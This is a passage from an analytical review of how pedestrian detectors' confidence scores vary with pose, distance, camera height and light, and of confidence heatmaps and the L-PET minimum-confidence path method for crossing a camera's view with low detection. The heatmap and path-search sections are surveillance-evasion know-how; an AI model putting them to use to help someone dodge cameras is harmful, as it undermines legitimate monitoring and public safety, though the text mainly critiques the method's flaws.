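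The gap between front and side views depended on the detector and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, front views had a 1.4-point advantage with Cascade R-CNN and a 10.0-point advantage with CSP, a detector built for pedestrians. YOLOv12-X, a recent general-purpose detector, had almost no gap at a threshold of 0.5. Extra training on street pictures did not necessarily narrow the gap. At the 0.75 threshold, it cut the overall miss rate of a smaller YOLOv12 from 62.0% to 56.8% but widened the gap from 4.7 to 7.2 points.

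An older study, *Synscapes* (2018), found no side-view weakness. A version of Faster R-CNN trained on driving images performed about equally well on computer-generated pedestrians facing in four directions, but its performance dropped sharply at around 50 metres.

Leg position may explain part of the disagreement. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used the positions of hips, knees and ankles to separate people with straight legs close together from people with a bent knee or legs apart. The detectors missed the first group more often, by 6.8 points on average at a threshold of 0.25. For YOLOv12-X at 0.5, the difference was 14.8 points, far larger than any of its differences for body angle. The person in the experiment by Shams and colleagues stood still, probably with legs together, which looks narrow from the side, whereas a walker's stride looks wide and distinctive. The experiment may therefore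 overstate how much a walker's score would drop when they turn side-on.

When an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, an ear or the nose. A low wall or a parked car could therefore lower a pedestrian's score more than a change of body angle would.

### Longer distances and higher cameras

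Most measurements from farther away come from drones. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) groups drone pictures by how much ground each pixel covers, which increases with flying height and the width of the lens's view. Its YOLOv8 detector, trained on drone pictures of the same mountain, found 95% of people when a pixel covered 0.5 to 1 centimetre, 70% at 5 to 5.5 centimetres and only 14% at 6 to 6.5 centimetres. In that last range, shoulders 45 centimetres wide span about seven pixels.

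The detector sometimes missed people even when the pictures had enough pixels. On later flights over the mountain, it found between 37% and 68% of people at 2 to 2.5 centimetres per pixel, compared with 95% previously. The study attributes the drop to its training pictures, which showed only about 28 people, mostly grouped on one path. The day of the later flights was also foggy.

Detectors seem to work best on people who appear about as large as those in their training images. Venkat and Anjali flew their drone at four heights and compared the standard YOLO11n, trained on everyday photographs, with a version they trained on aerial pictures. The table shows how often the walker was among the 16 highest-scoring points. For the aerial version, it gives results for the whole picture shrunk to 1,280 pixels wide and for the picture cut into full-resolution tiles.

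| Drone height | Samples | Everyday photographs, best result | Aerial training, whole picture | Aerial training, tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.3 m | 52 | 88.5% | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| 60.3 m | 26 | 17.9% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| 89.2 m | 8 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 117.5 m | 109 | 15.6% | 89.0% | 91.7% |

With tiles, the aerial detector almost always found the walker from 117.5 metres and almost never from 9.3 metres, where the person appeared much larger. Both results come from one walker, who wore red on bright gravel. When someone in earth-coloured clothes stayed still at 60 metres or more, even the best YOLO11n setting ranked them among its top 16 points in no more than 7.5% of samples. With a bright vest, this rose to 95% at 60 metres and 100% at 90 metres. Pose, cover and height also differed between clips, so the vest may not explain the whole change, but clothing clearly can't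 be ignored when a test uses only one outfit.

Drones fly much higher than most street cameras are mounted. The closest match to a high street camera is a test in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), which used fixed, elevated views of pedestrians. YOLOv8m-Pose, a detector that also marks people's joints, found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another. It found 9% in a third scene, filmed from almost directly overhead, but that figure comes from only six frames. These results used images 1,280 pixels wide. At the default of 640, a short trial produced at most five detections per model in each of the first two scenes.

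*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that Cascade R-CNN loses 50% of its accuracy on one aerial collection compared with ground-level pictures, and Faster R-CNN loses 30% on another. People in aerial pictures are usually both smaller and seen from above, so it is hard to say how much of the loss comes from the steep camera angle and how much from size.

A steeper camera angle can improve detection. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) compared drone pictures taken at 30, 60 and 100 metres, with the camera tilted down by 30° or 90°. Detectors did consistently better on pictures taken from straight above, probably because objects hide each other less from there. The test covered objects in general. From above, a car keeps a clear outline but little of a pedestrian is visible beyond the head and shoulders, so the advantage may be smaller for people,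 except in crowds.

Training on aerial pictures can overcome much of this difficulty. In *AegisBench* (2026), detectors trained on aerial rescue pictures found 75–79% of people in wilderness scenes from high up and 88–89% in staged scenes from lower down. Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues flew a drone over a university campus with a small YOLOv8 trained on aerial pictures (*End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, 2026). They judged its performance best at 25 metres with the camera tilted 50° down, even though people looked squashed from there. The detector still missed some people standing near banners, or on grass in clothes of a similar colour, but they did not count how many.

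If a detector trained on everyday photographs runs on a camera 8 metres up, its scores should therefore be lowest at the far end of the street and close to the pole. Scores should be higher in the band between them, where people appear large enough and the view is not too steep. The width of that band depends on the lens, the detector and how much the software shrinks the picture, so the operator can't calculate it from the camera's height alone.

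## How lighting changes the score

A person's detection score at a given spot also depends on the light, which changes through the day. Darkness usually makes people harder to detect, but in several experiments a detector did better in dimmer conditions. An operator therefore can't tell from the hour alone when detection will be least reliable.

### What light does to a picture

Each pixel of a camera's sensor turns incoming light into electrons and measures how many it has collected by the end of the exposure. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, describe two kinds of noise in this measurement. Shot noise arises because light arrives at random moments, so two equally lit pixels collect different numbers of electrons. Readout noise comes from the camera's circuits. Together they give:

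relative noise = √(N + r²) / N

Here N is the average number of electrons per pixel and r is the readout noise, also in electrons. If r is 3, the noise is about 3% of the signal at 1,000 electrons and 44% at 10. A coat 20% darker than the wall behind it stands out clearly at 1,000 electrons, but at 10 the difference is smaller than the noise in a single pixel.

Pais and colleagues darkened pictures of 500 well-lit people in steps, adding realistic noise, and ran a version of Cascade R-CNN on them. Average precision fell from 30 at 1,000 electrons to 10 or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons the detector found nobody. The researchers did not raise the camera's gain, the amplification that cameras normally apply in the dark, so the detector might work in somewhat less light with an ordinary camera. On real pictures, precision barely changed with the light level, but fewer than 100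 of the 9,650 people in those pictures had an average below 100 electrons, so the real pictures hardly tested the darkest conditions.

Gain amplifies the noise along with the picture, so cameras also lengthen the exposure in the dark, which blurs anything that moves. Someone crossing the view at 1.4 metres per second moves 4.7 centimetres in 1/30 of a second. With the earlier example lens, which has a focal length of 960 pixels, this smears a person 10 metres away over 4.5 pixels, compared with a trunk width of about 24 pixels from the side. At 1/500 of a second, the smear is about 0.3 pixels. A person walking straight towards the camera blurs much less.

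*Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) notes that low light also reduces contrast and changes which features are visible. Bright light causes different problems. A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, and once it is full, or saturated, it records white whatever is in front of it. Strong light can also scatter inside the lens, causing streaks or a pale haze called flare. On a sunny street, a camera exposed for the bright side may show people in the shade as nearly black, and the edge of a shadow can split a person into light and dark parts.

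### One person in four lighting conditions

Shams and colleagues repeated their one-person experiment at about 11:00 in direct sunlight, at about 16:00 and 20:00, and in a laboratory. Faster R-CNN's scores stayed between 0.99 and 1.0 in the morning and afternoon, but fell as low as 0.55 at night and 0.57 in the laboratory. The scores of YOLOv3, SSD and RTMDet varied with the person's position in all four conditions.

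Body angle could matter much more at night than in daylight. With the camera at 1.8 metres and the person 5 metres away, DiffusionDet's afternoon scores were between 0.96 and 0.98 at all eight angles. At night, the front and back views still scored 0.97, but the other six scored between 0.42 and 0.64.

Darker was not always worse. These are YOLOv3's scores with the camera at 0.6 metres, averaged over the eight body angles:

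| Conditions | 2.5 m away | 5 m away | 10 m away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Afternoon | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Night | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Laboratory | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

At 10 metres, YOLOv3 scored the person higher at night than in the afternoon at every angle, and it did the same with the camera at 1.8 metres. SSD's average at 10 metres, with the lowest camera, rose from 0.59 in the afternoon to 0.97 at night. But at 2.5 metres, YOLOv3 did worse at night. Its night scores follow the same pattern as its laboratory scores, with a peak at 5 metres, which suggests that artificial light affected them. A lamp might, for example, have lit the person against a dark, plain background.

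The experiment can't establish how lighting changes the score, because Shams and colleagues ranked the outdoor conditions by brightness without reporting any light measurements. The sun also moves between 11:00 and 16:00, so shadows fall differently and the person may be lit from another side. At 20:00 it can be dark or still daylight, depending on the season, and after dark someone under a street lamp receives far more light than someone between two lamps. Even lux readings, which measure the light falling on a person, would not fully describe what reaches the camera, because a black coat reflects little of that light and a white shirt reflects most of it.

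For the same reason, a map of weak areas made at one time of day may not hold at another.

### Flashing lights next to a car

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how emergency lights affect the detection of cars, rather than people. They started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They mounted emergency lights on ordinary cars, filmed them with a Tesla's front camera, other driver-assistance cameras and a phone, and ran detectors on the footage.

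SSD's score for the car was 0.98 in one frame from the Tesla's camera with the lights off, and 0.03 in another with the lights on. The scores of YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN also dropped below 0.4 at times. In footage from another camera, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, matching the flashing of the lights. The researchers added trackers, programs that link detections from one frame to the next, but these did not make up for the missed detections.

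The researchers tested the effect of darkness by placing a phone 5 metres from a car and filming ten videos as daylight faded, measuring the light each time. With the flashing lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest video and 0.59 at 0 lux. With the lights off, its scores stayed high even in the dark, so at this distance the drop came from bright lights in dark surroundings rather than from darkness alone.

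Faster R-CNN's average score was highest at 10 metres among the five distances tested, which ranged from 3 to 30 metres. At 3 metres the lights saturated much of the picture, and at 30 metres the car filled only 0.9% of it and disappeared behind the flare. In the worst frames at both distances, the detector did not find the car. Longer exposures made the scores less stable, and higher gain made them more stable.

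On the project's website, Feldman and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect caused the Tesla crashes, since those cars also used other sensors. Headlights and bright signs are more likely sources of flare for a street camera. Flare could hide a pedestrian more easily than a car, because a pedestrian takes up much less of the picture, but Feldman and colleagues did not test this.

### Finding people at night

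How much darkness affects the detection of pedestrians depends heavily on the detector. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 driving pictures taken by day and night. They labelled people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. The table gives miss rates for four of the detectors and the average of all eight:

| Detector | Adults, day | Adults, night | Children, day | Children, night |
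| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.5% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| YOLOX | 10.8% | 17.8% | 40.8% | 54.9% |
| ALFNet | 26.5% | 65.1% | 49.4% | 83.1% |
| PRNet | 34.8% | 72.6% | 56.9% | 93.0% |
| Average of eight | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 63.2% |

The miss rate for adults was only 2.8 percentage points higher at night than by day for Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, but almost 40 points higher for ALFNet and PRNet, which were designed for pedestrians. Lighting may not explain all of the difference, because the day and night pictures come partly from different collections.

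Faster R-CNN's small loss fits with its results in the one-person experiment, where even its lowest night-time average stayed above 0.5. Faster R-CNN was also the most robust detector when *AegisBench* darkened aerial rescue pictures.

A detector can also fail almost completely. *AegisBench* tested a YOLOv11 model trained on staged rescue scenes on 300 real drone pictures taken at dusk or night. The model found 2 of the 759 people in them. It had not been trained on pictures from that collection, though, so darkness may not be the only reason.

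Training on night pictures helps detectors find people at night. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) tested detectors on night pictures from EuroCity Persons, a collection filmed from cars in European cities. Two detectors fine-tuned on real night pictures each missed 7% of people who were reasonably large and visible. They missed 11% and 13% of people who appeared small, and 22% and 28% of those who were partly hidden. The researchers also used an image generator to turn day pictures into night ones. One detector trained on only these generated pictures missed 9% of reasonably visible people, and 8% when some real night pictures were added to its training. An operator without labelled night footage could therefore get close to the same result, at least for people in clear view.

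### Braking tests and reflective clothing

Most public tests of pedestrian detection at night measure whether a car brakes. In August 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, introduced a night-time test of automatic braking for pedestrians. Only 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, according to its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

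The American motoring association AAA drove cars at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) towards a robotic dummy crossing the road at night. The cars avoided hitting it in 60% of cases in 2025, up from none in 2019, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025).

Clothing that makes people conspicuous to drivers does not reliably help these systems. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a test of three 2023 models, also at 25 miles per hour. The researchers dressed a dummy in four outfits and lit the crossing with 0, 10 or 20 lux, the last being the level recommended by the US government. The table shows how much two of the cars slowed on average with low-beam headlights:

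| Car and added light | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. More light helped both cars when the dummy wore black, but the Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, so the failures are not inevitable. In AAA's test, the results with high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's news article *AAA*.

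A braking test measures the combined performance of the headlights, the sensors, the detector, the rules for when to brake and the brakes. A car that fails to slow may still have detected the dummy with a high score, so the results can't be converted into confidence scores.

Reflective strips may also affect a street camera differently. The strips send light back towards its source, so they appear bright to a camera on the car whose headlights are lighting them. A camera high on a pole is usually well away from that beam and would probably pick up much less of the glare.

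### Differences between groups of people

Li and colleagues also tested whether detectors miss some groups of people more often than others, and whether low light widens the gaps. They used 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone, assigned by people looking at the pictures.

Across all the pictures, the eight detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Children appear smaller, which probably explains much of this gap. The gap was 22.5 percentage points by day and 25.5 at night. Li and colleagues conclude that low light makes the bias worse, but the evidence for that is weak. The largest set of night pictures included only 68 children, and the published percentages imply about 71 at night overall. A miss rate of 63% in a group that small has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, much more than the 3-point change in the gap. The gap also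 grew at night for only five of the eight detectors and shrank for the other three.

The gender result is based on larger samples, with 1,265 men and 1,318 women in the main set of night pictures. By day, the average miss rates were almost identical, at 17.2% for men and 17.3% for women. At night, they rose to 33.2% for men and 36.6% for women. All eight detectors missed women more often at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The gap also tended to widen as picture contrast fell. Differences in height or clothing could partly explain it.

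By day, the average miss rates for people with light and dark skin were nearly equal. At night, the detectors missed 47.2% of people with light skin and 44.0% of people with dark skin, but the percentages imply that only about 119 people with dark skin appeared in the night pictures. Lower contrast made dark-skinned people harder for some detectors to find and light-skinned people harder for others, so these results don't clearly show that low light consistently disadvantages either group.

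## How weak areas are mapped in a real scene

On a busy street, nobody can separate the effects of distance, body angle, light and obstacles, so Shams and colleagues measured them together. They ran detectors on hours of footage from fixed cameras and calculated the average confidence score in each part of the picture. The maps show where the detectors gave low scores to the people they found, not where they missed people.

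### From boxes to a heatmap

A confidence heatmap gives each pixel the average score of the person boxes that covered it during a recording:

heatmap value = sum of the scores of all person boxes covering the pixel / number of those boxes

The program starts with two grids of zeros, each the size of the picture. For every box, it adds the score to all the pixels inside the box on the first grid, and adds 1 to the same pixels on the second. At the end, it divides the first grid by the second wherever the second is not zero, which gives the average score at each pixel. The second grid, which Shams and colleagues call a detection heatmap, shows how many boxes went into each average.

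Suppose a picture has only 3 by 3 pixels, and the detector draws three boxes during the recording. A box with a score of 0.9 covers the left and middle columns, one with 0.6 covers the middle column, and one with 0.3 covers the lower two pixels of the middle and right columns. The table gives each pixel's heatmap value, with the number of boxes in brackets:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
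| Top | 0.9 (1) | 0.75 (2) | none (0) |
| Centre | 0.9 (1) | 0.6 (3) | 0.3 (1) |
| Bottom | 0.9 (1) | 0.6 (3) | 0.3 (1) |

All three boxes cover the central pixel, so its value is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6. No box covers the top right pixel, and its value stays at zero. Such pixels could be mistaken for the weakest spots on the map, so Shams and colleagues remove them before searching for a path. This excludes sky and walls, but also any spot where the detector missed every passer-by, although someone avoiding detection would most like to walk there.

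### Three streets and 85 maps

Shams and colleagues used public recordings, each about four hours long, from cameras overlooking Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo (six recordings), Broadway in New York (six) and Castro Street in San Francisco (five). They took one frame every two seconds, or about 7,200 per recording, and mapped each recording separately for each of the five detectors. *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots* (2024), the summary of a talk Shams gave at the hacker conference DEF CON, covers the same scenes and detectors but treats the weak areas as a loophole for criminals rather than an aid to privacy.

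At Shibuya Crossing, scores were low in large areas far from the camera and in an area close to it, where a pole partly hides people as they pass. Low scores are expected far from the camera because distant people take up few pixels. Scores also varied with location on Broadway and Castro Street, but Shams and colleagues do not describe the weak areas there or test what caused them.

They also averaged the map values along 100 random paths through each map, which gives a rough idea of its overall level. These are the averages for Faster R-CNN:

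| Scene | Daytime | Sunrise, afternoon, sunset or evening | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shibuya Crossing | 0.68, 0.82 | 0.59 (afternoon), 0.58 (evening) | 0.71, 0.64 |
| Broadway | 0.70, 0.59, 0.69 | – | 0.62, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Castro Street | 0.62 | 0.68 (sunrise), 0.62 (sunset) | 0.64, 0.64 |

Time of day explains only part of the variation. The two daytime recordings at Shibuya differ by 0.14, while the first is within 0.04 of both night recordings. On Castro Street, darkness made almost no difference. Weather or crowd size may account for some of this, but the paper gives no figures for either. Small differences may also come from the random choice of paths.

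A map also reflects what people usually do at each spot. Someone who crosses the view in 20 seconds appears in about ten of the sampled frames, while someone who waits a minute at the kerb appears in 30 and so counts three times as much. If nearly everyone crosses a spot side-on to the camera, its low value may be due to body angle, and someone facing the camera there might score much higher.

### The people missing from the average

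The most serious problem is that the heatmap, like the averages in the one-person experiment, leaves out misses. Suppose 100 people walk through each of two spots. At the first, the detector finds 10 of them, with an average score of 0.9. At the second, it finds 95, with an average score of 0.6. The heatmap shows only the averages, so the second spot looks weaker. Anyone who used the map to avoid detection would choose that spot, where the detector missed 5 people, over the first, where it missed 90.

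The count map does not solve this. It would show 10 boxes at the first spot and 95 at the second, but it would also show 10 at a spot that only 10 people visited and where all of them were detected.

Averages for whole recordings show that the score and the detection rate can diverge on real streets, though less dramatically. Faster R-CNN found 83% of the sampled people in the sunset recording on Castro Street, with an average score of 0.82. In the evening recording at Shibuya, it found 87%, with a lower average score of 0.71. The true detection rates are probably lower, because Shams and colleagues used SSD to pick one person from each frame, which excluded anyone SSD missed. When they tested SSD, it found only 18% of the people it had been used to pick, which suggests that they used different settings for the selection and the test.

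A minimum score for boxes can make the map even more misleading. The software probably used a minimum of about 0.3, since Shams and colleagues report no path average below that. Suppose three people at one spot score 0.31, 0.32 and 0.90, an average of 0.51. If worse light lowers each score by 0.05, the first two fall below 0.3 and are left out of the average. The map value then rises to 0.85, even though all three people have become harder to detect.

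False detections distort the map too, because the program averages every box labelled "person" without checking whether it contains one. With a fixed camera, the same mistake can recur in every frame. If the detector gave a score of 0.35 to a mannequin in a shop window in all 7,200 frames, and 0.9 to 500 boxes around real people in front of it, the average would be 0.39. The map would show a weak area even though the detector works well on real people there.

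*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) uses a different heatmap, which shows the gap between the average confidence score and the precision in each part of the picture. Such a map would reveal the mannequin, since none of the boxes around it is correct, but it would leave out people the detector draws no box around.

### Pixels and pavement

A heatmap shows scores across the image, but a pedestrian has to choose a position on the ground. With the earlier example lens, a person 10 metres away fills a box about 163 pixels high and 43 wide, so a single detection adds the same score to around 7,000 pixels, from the person's head to their shoes, including background in the corners of the box.

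When the camera is high up, the top of the box covers ground behind the person. From a camera 8 metres up, the head of a 1.7-metre-tall person standing 10 metres from the pole lines up with pavement 12.7 metres away. At 35 metres, it lines up with pavement 44 metres away. The map value for a patch of ground 40 metres away therefore includes the scores of people standing directly in front of it, as near as about 32 metres from the pole. If those people are easier to detect, their scores can hide a weak spot. The blurring is worst at the far end of the scene, where the weak areas at Shibuya were largest.

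The map's scale also varies with distance. From the same camera, one row of pixels covers about 2 centimetres of pavement at 10 metres and 17 centimetres at 35 metres. Some pixels do not show ground. A stretch of wall can get a value because people's heads passed in front of it, even though nobody could stand there.

It is possible to convert the picture into a ground plan. In a warning system for cyclists and pedestrians, Turkcan takes the middle of a box's bottom edge as the point where the person touches the ground. The software then works out where the line of sight through that pixel meets the pavement:

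distance from the pole = camera height / tan(angle of the line of sight below horizontal)

A line of sight angled 45° down from a camera 8 metres up meets the ground 8 metres from the pole. Lines of sight above the horizon never meet the ground, so the software marks their pixels as invalid. The method requires the camera's height and tilt and a careful measurement of the lens, and it assumes flat ground. Turkcan calculated an error of about 25 centimetres for pedestrians up to 25 metres straight ahead, assuming the box fits the person exactly. The error grows if something hides the person's feet. If a parked car cuts the box off 1 metre above the ground, the formula places someone 10 metres from an 8-metre pole about 1.4 metres too far away.

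### Using a map at another hour or on another street

Shams and colleagues say that a heatmap is valid only for the place, lighting conditions and detector design it came from. They do not report testing this, for example by using a morning map to predict evening scores.

The overall level of the map values varied between the two daytime recordings at Shibuya and depended heavily on the detector. Averaged over random paths in all 17 recordings, the map value was 0.65 for Faster R-CNN and 0.37 for RTMDet.

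Confidence scores can change overall without the weak areas moving. If every score were 0.1 lower in the evening, the same spots would still be the weakest. Ranking the spots on both maps and comparing the order would show whether the weak areas had moved. Some probably last, because the pole at Shibuya and the far side of the crossing stay where they are. Those caused by a shadow or a street lamp would come and go with the light.

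*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, describes a system that relied on some of this persistence. It used a robot's earlier visits to a place to predict how well its pedestrian detector would work there, and let the robot drive itself only where the prediction was good enough. The survey also notes that robots often meet the same daily and seasonal changes again. An operator could similarly keep a set of maps for one camera and use the one that best matches the current light, but would have to check each map against new footage.

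### Counting everyone who passed

A better map would show, for each patch of ground, the share of people the detector finds:

detection rate = people detected in the patch / people truly present in the patch

The two invented spots would then have detection rates of 10% and 95%, and the first would correctly appear weaker. Each map would apply to a stated detector, detection threshold and time of day. A patch where the detector missed everyone would have a rate of 0% instead of being left off the map, and only patches that nobody visited would be blank.

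The difficulty is finding out how many people were present. The most direct way is to label the footage by hand, but this would take a very long time for four hours of a crowded crossing. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014) reduces the work by estimating the number of misses from a sample. A person examines randomly chosen parts of the pictures where the detector found nothing, and stops after finding a set number of missed objects. Setting a smaller number saves time but makes the estimate less reliable. For a map, the operator would need a separate sample from each patch of ground.

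An operator can also send people through the scene while tracking their positions separately. In *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024), a pedestrian carried a satellite positioning device accurate to a few centimetres through a closed test site. A detection counted as correct if it was within 1.5 metres of the pedestrian's true position. This method reveals misses even where no camera can see the person, but a few test walkers can't represent the variety of people on a public street.

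Tracking software can find some misses without labelling. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) followed cars from frame to frame and looked for gaps, where the tracker predicted a car but the detector drew no box. Because trackers also make mistakes, a second program classified each gap as a real miss or not. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, its average precision at picking out real misses was 92 out of 100, compared with 71 for treating every gap as a miss. But the tracker can only follow an object that the detector has found at least once, so someone who stayed in weak areas all the way across would never be tracked.

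A second, independent count could reveal some of these people. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar registers, describes how demographers compare two incomplete counts to estimate how many people both have missed. Suppose one detector finds 60 people at a spot, another finds 50, and 40 people appear in both counts. The second detector found 40 of the first one's 60, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of everyone, its 50 detections imply 75 people, so both detectors missed 5. The estimate is too low if the detectors tend to miss the same people, which is likely when both were trained on similar photographs. A second camera with a different view would be a better check.

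Researchers already have data of this kind for one small area. *MVDGC* (2026) describes WildTrack, outdoor footage from seven synchronised cameras covering 12 by 36 metres of ground. Its 400 frames each show about 20 pedestrians, and each pedestrian is visible to nearly four cameras on average. That makes about 8,000 recorded positions, or fewer than 19 per square metre. If a detector found half the people in a one-metre square, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points. Squares 2 metres wide would contain about 74 positions each and reduce the margin to about 11 points, or somewhat more because the same people appear in several frames. A four-hour recording of a busy crossing contains far more people, so it could support a finer map if someone could establish who was there.

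## How a minimum-confidence path is computed and what it achieved

Finding a route through the low-confidence areas of a scene's heatmap is a standard mathematical problem. Shams and colleagues' Location-Based Privacy-Enhancing Technique (L-PET) solves it by finding a path between two points that keeps the highest confidence value along the way as low as possible. For Faster R-CNN, the highest value on these minimum-confidence paths was on average 0.09 lower than on direct paths across the same heatmaps. The reduction was much smaller at Shibuya Crossing than on Castro Street.

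### What the walker has to know

Shams and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who wants to cross a scene with little or no detection, for example because the camera streams publicly on the internet. They assume this person can get footage from the camera, knows which detector the system runs, and can use both to make a heatmap. They also assume the person can reach the place and move through it freely.

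Earlier methods of hiding from detectors often used masks, glasses, hats, make-up or shirts with computed patterns. According to Shams and colleagues, these methods require expertise and access to the detector's internal weights. Other researchers have aimed projectors, lasers or infrared light at the camera or the scene, which bystanders might notice. With L-PET, the walker needs no equipment on the street and no access to the weights, because they only have to run the detector on recorded footage and look at its scores.

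Knowing the detector is probably the hardest condition to meet. An operator has little reason to publish which model it uses, and a map made with one design does not apply to another. Even knowing the design might not be enough, because a supplier can retrain a public model on its own pictures, which could move the low-confidence areas. Shams and colleagues point out that research on fooling machine-learning systems usually makes such assumptions, but that doesn't show how often they hold on real streets.

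Free movement is also a generous assumption. L-PET takes no account of traffic, red lights or other pedestrians standing in the way.

### A search on sixteen pixels

L-PET treats the heatmap as a network. Each pixel where the detector has drawn at least one person box becomes a node, which carries the pixel's heatmap value. Links connect each node to up to eight adjacent nodes, including diagonal ones. A 1,920 by 1,080 pixel picture would have about 2 million nodes and 8 million links if people had appeared everywhere in it.

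An invented picture of 4 by 4 pixels is small enough to search by hand. The walker wants to get from A1 to A4:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.3 (start) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 (end) |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The search is a modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a method from the 1950s for finding shortest routes. The ordinary version adds up the cost of each step. L-PET instead keeps, for every pixel, the lowest maximum found so far on any route to it from the start. This figure begins at 0 for the start and at infinity for all other pixels. The program repeatedly picks the unfinished pixel u with the lowest figure and updates each unfinished neighbour v:

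new figure for v = min(old figure for v, max(figure for u, heatmap value of v))

On the invented grid, the search runs as follows:

1. From A1, the program reaches B1 with a figure of 0.2, A2 with 0.3 and B2 with 0.9.
2. B1 has the lowest figure, so it comes next. From there the program reaches C2 with 0.6 and C1 with 0.7.
3. A2 follows and leads to A3 with 0.8 and B3 with 0.9.
4. C2 now has the lowest figure among the unfinished pixels, and it leads to D3 with 0.6.
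5. From D3, the program reaches C4, then B4, and finally A4, all with 0.6. The heatmap values of B4 and A4 are lower than that, but the route to them has already crossed a 0.6.

The program also records which pixel each figure came from, so it can trace the route back from the end: A1, B1, C2, D3, C4, B4, A4. No route can stay below 0.6, because every route must cross the third column, where the lowest value is 0.6.

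Other goals would produce other routes:

| Goal | Route | Highest value | Sum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest maximum (L-PET) | A1, B1, C2, D3, C4, B4, A4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| Lowest sum | A1, A2, A3, A4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Lowest average | A1, B1, A2, A3, A4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.36 |

Minimising the sum favours short routes, even if they cross a high value. Minimising the average rewards detours through low-value pixels, even if they avoid no high values. In the third route, the detour through B1 only offsets the 0.8 crossed later. If a route could revisit pixels, going back and forth between A1 and B1 enough times would bring the average arbitrarily close to 0.25, even though the route would still have to cross the 0.8.

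Shams and colleagues write that the walker wants both a low maximum and a low average confidence, but their algorithm minimises only the maximum. On the invented grid, L-PET's route has the highest average of the three. The average fell on the real maps, but the algorithm does not guarantee that it will.

The algorithm also treats routes with the same maximum as equal. A detour from A1 through A2 to B1 would add a pixel to L-PET's route but leave the maximum at 0.6. On a real map, where one high value may be unavoidable, L-PET could therefore return a path with needless detours, or one that crosses several values just below the maximum when lower ones were available. Choosing the route with the lowest sum among those that share the lowest maximum would fix this, but the published algorithm does not do so.

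L-PET returns no solution if the pixels with past detections form separate islands and the start and end lie on different ones. It can also return a path that nobody could walk, because some pixels with heatmap values show walls rather than ground. The search treats the walker as a single pixel, so a path could pass through a narrow gap between two high-confidence areas even though a person's bounding box would overlap both.

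### Older versions of the problem

Mathematicians call a route with the lowest possible maximum a minimax path or bottleneck path. The reverse problem is to find the route through a computer network whose slowest link is as fast as possible. Researchers have also used bottleneck paths to join overlapping aerial photographs so that no part of the seam is easy to see.

The work most similar to L-PET comes from research on sensor networks, which are groups of small devices that might, for example, listen for vehicles crossing a field. *Coverage Problems in Wireless Ad-hoc Sensor Networks*, by Meguerdichian, Koushanfar and colleagues, looks for the path across such a field that stays as far as possible from the sensors, called the maximal breach path. A later paper from the same team, *Worst and Best-Case Coverage in Sensor Networks*, by Megerian, Koushanfar and colleagues, defines the breach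 of a path as its smallest distance to any sensor, which the maximal breach path makes as large as possible. L-PET makes the highest value on a path as small as possible, so the two problems are the same except that minimum and maximum are swapped.

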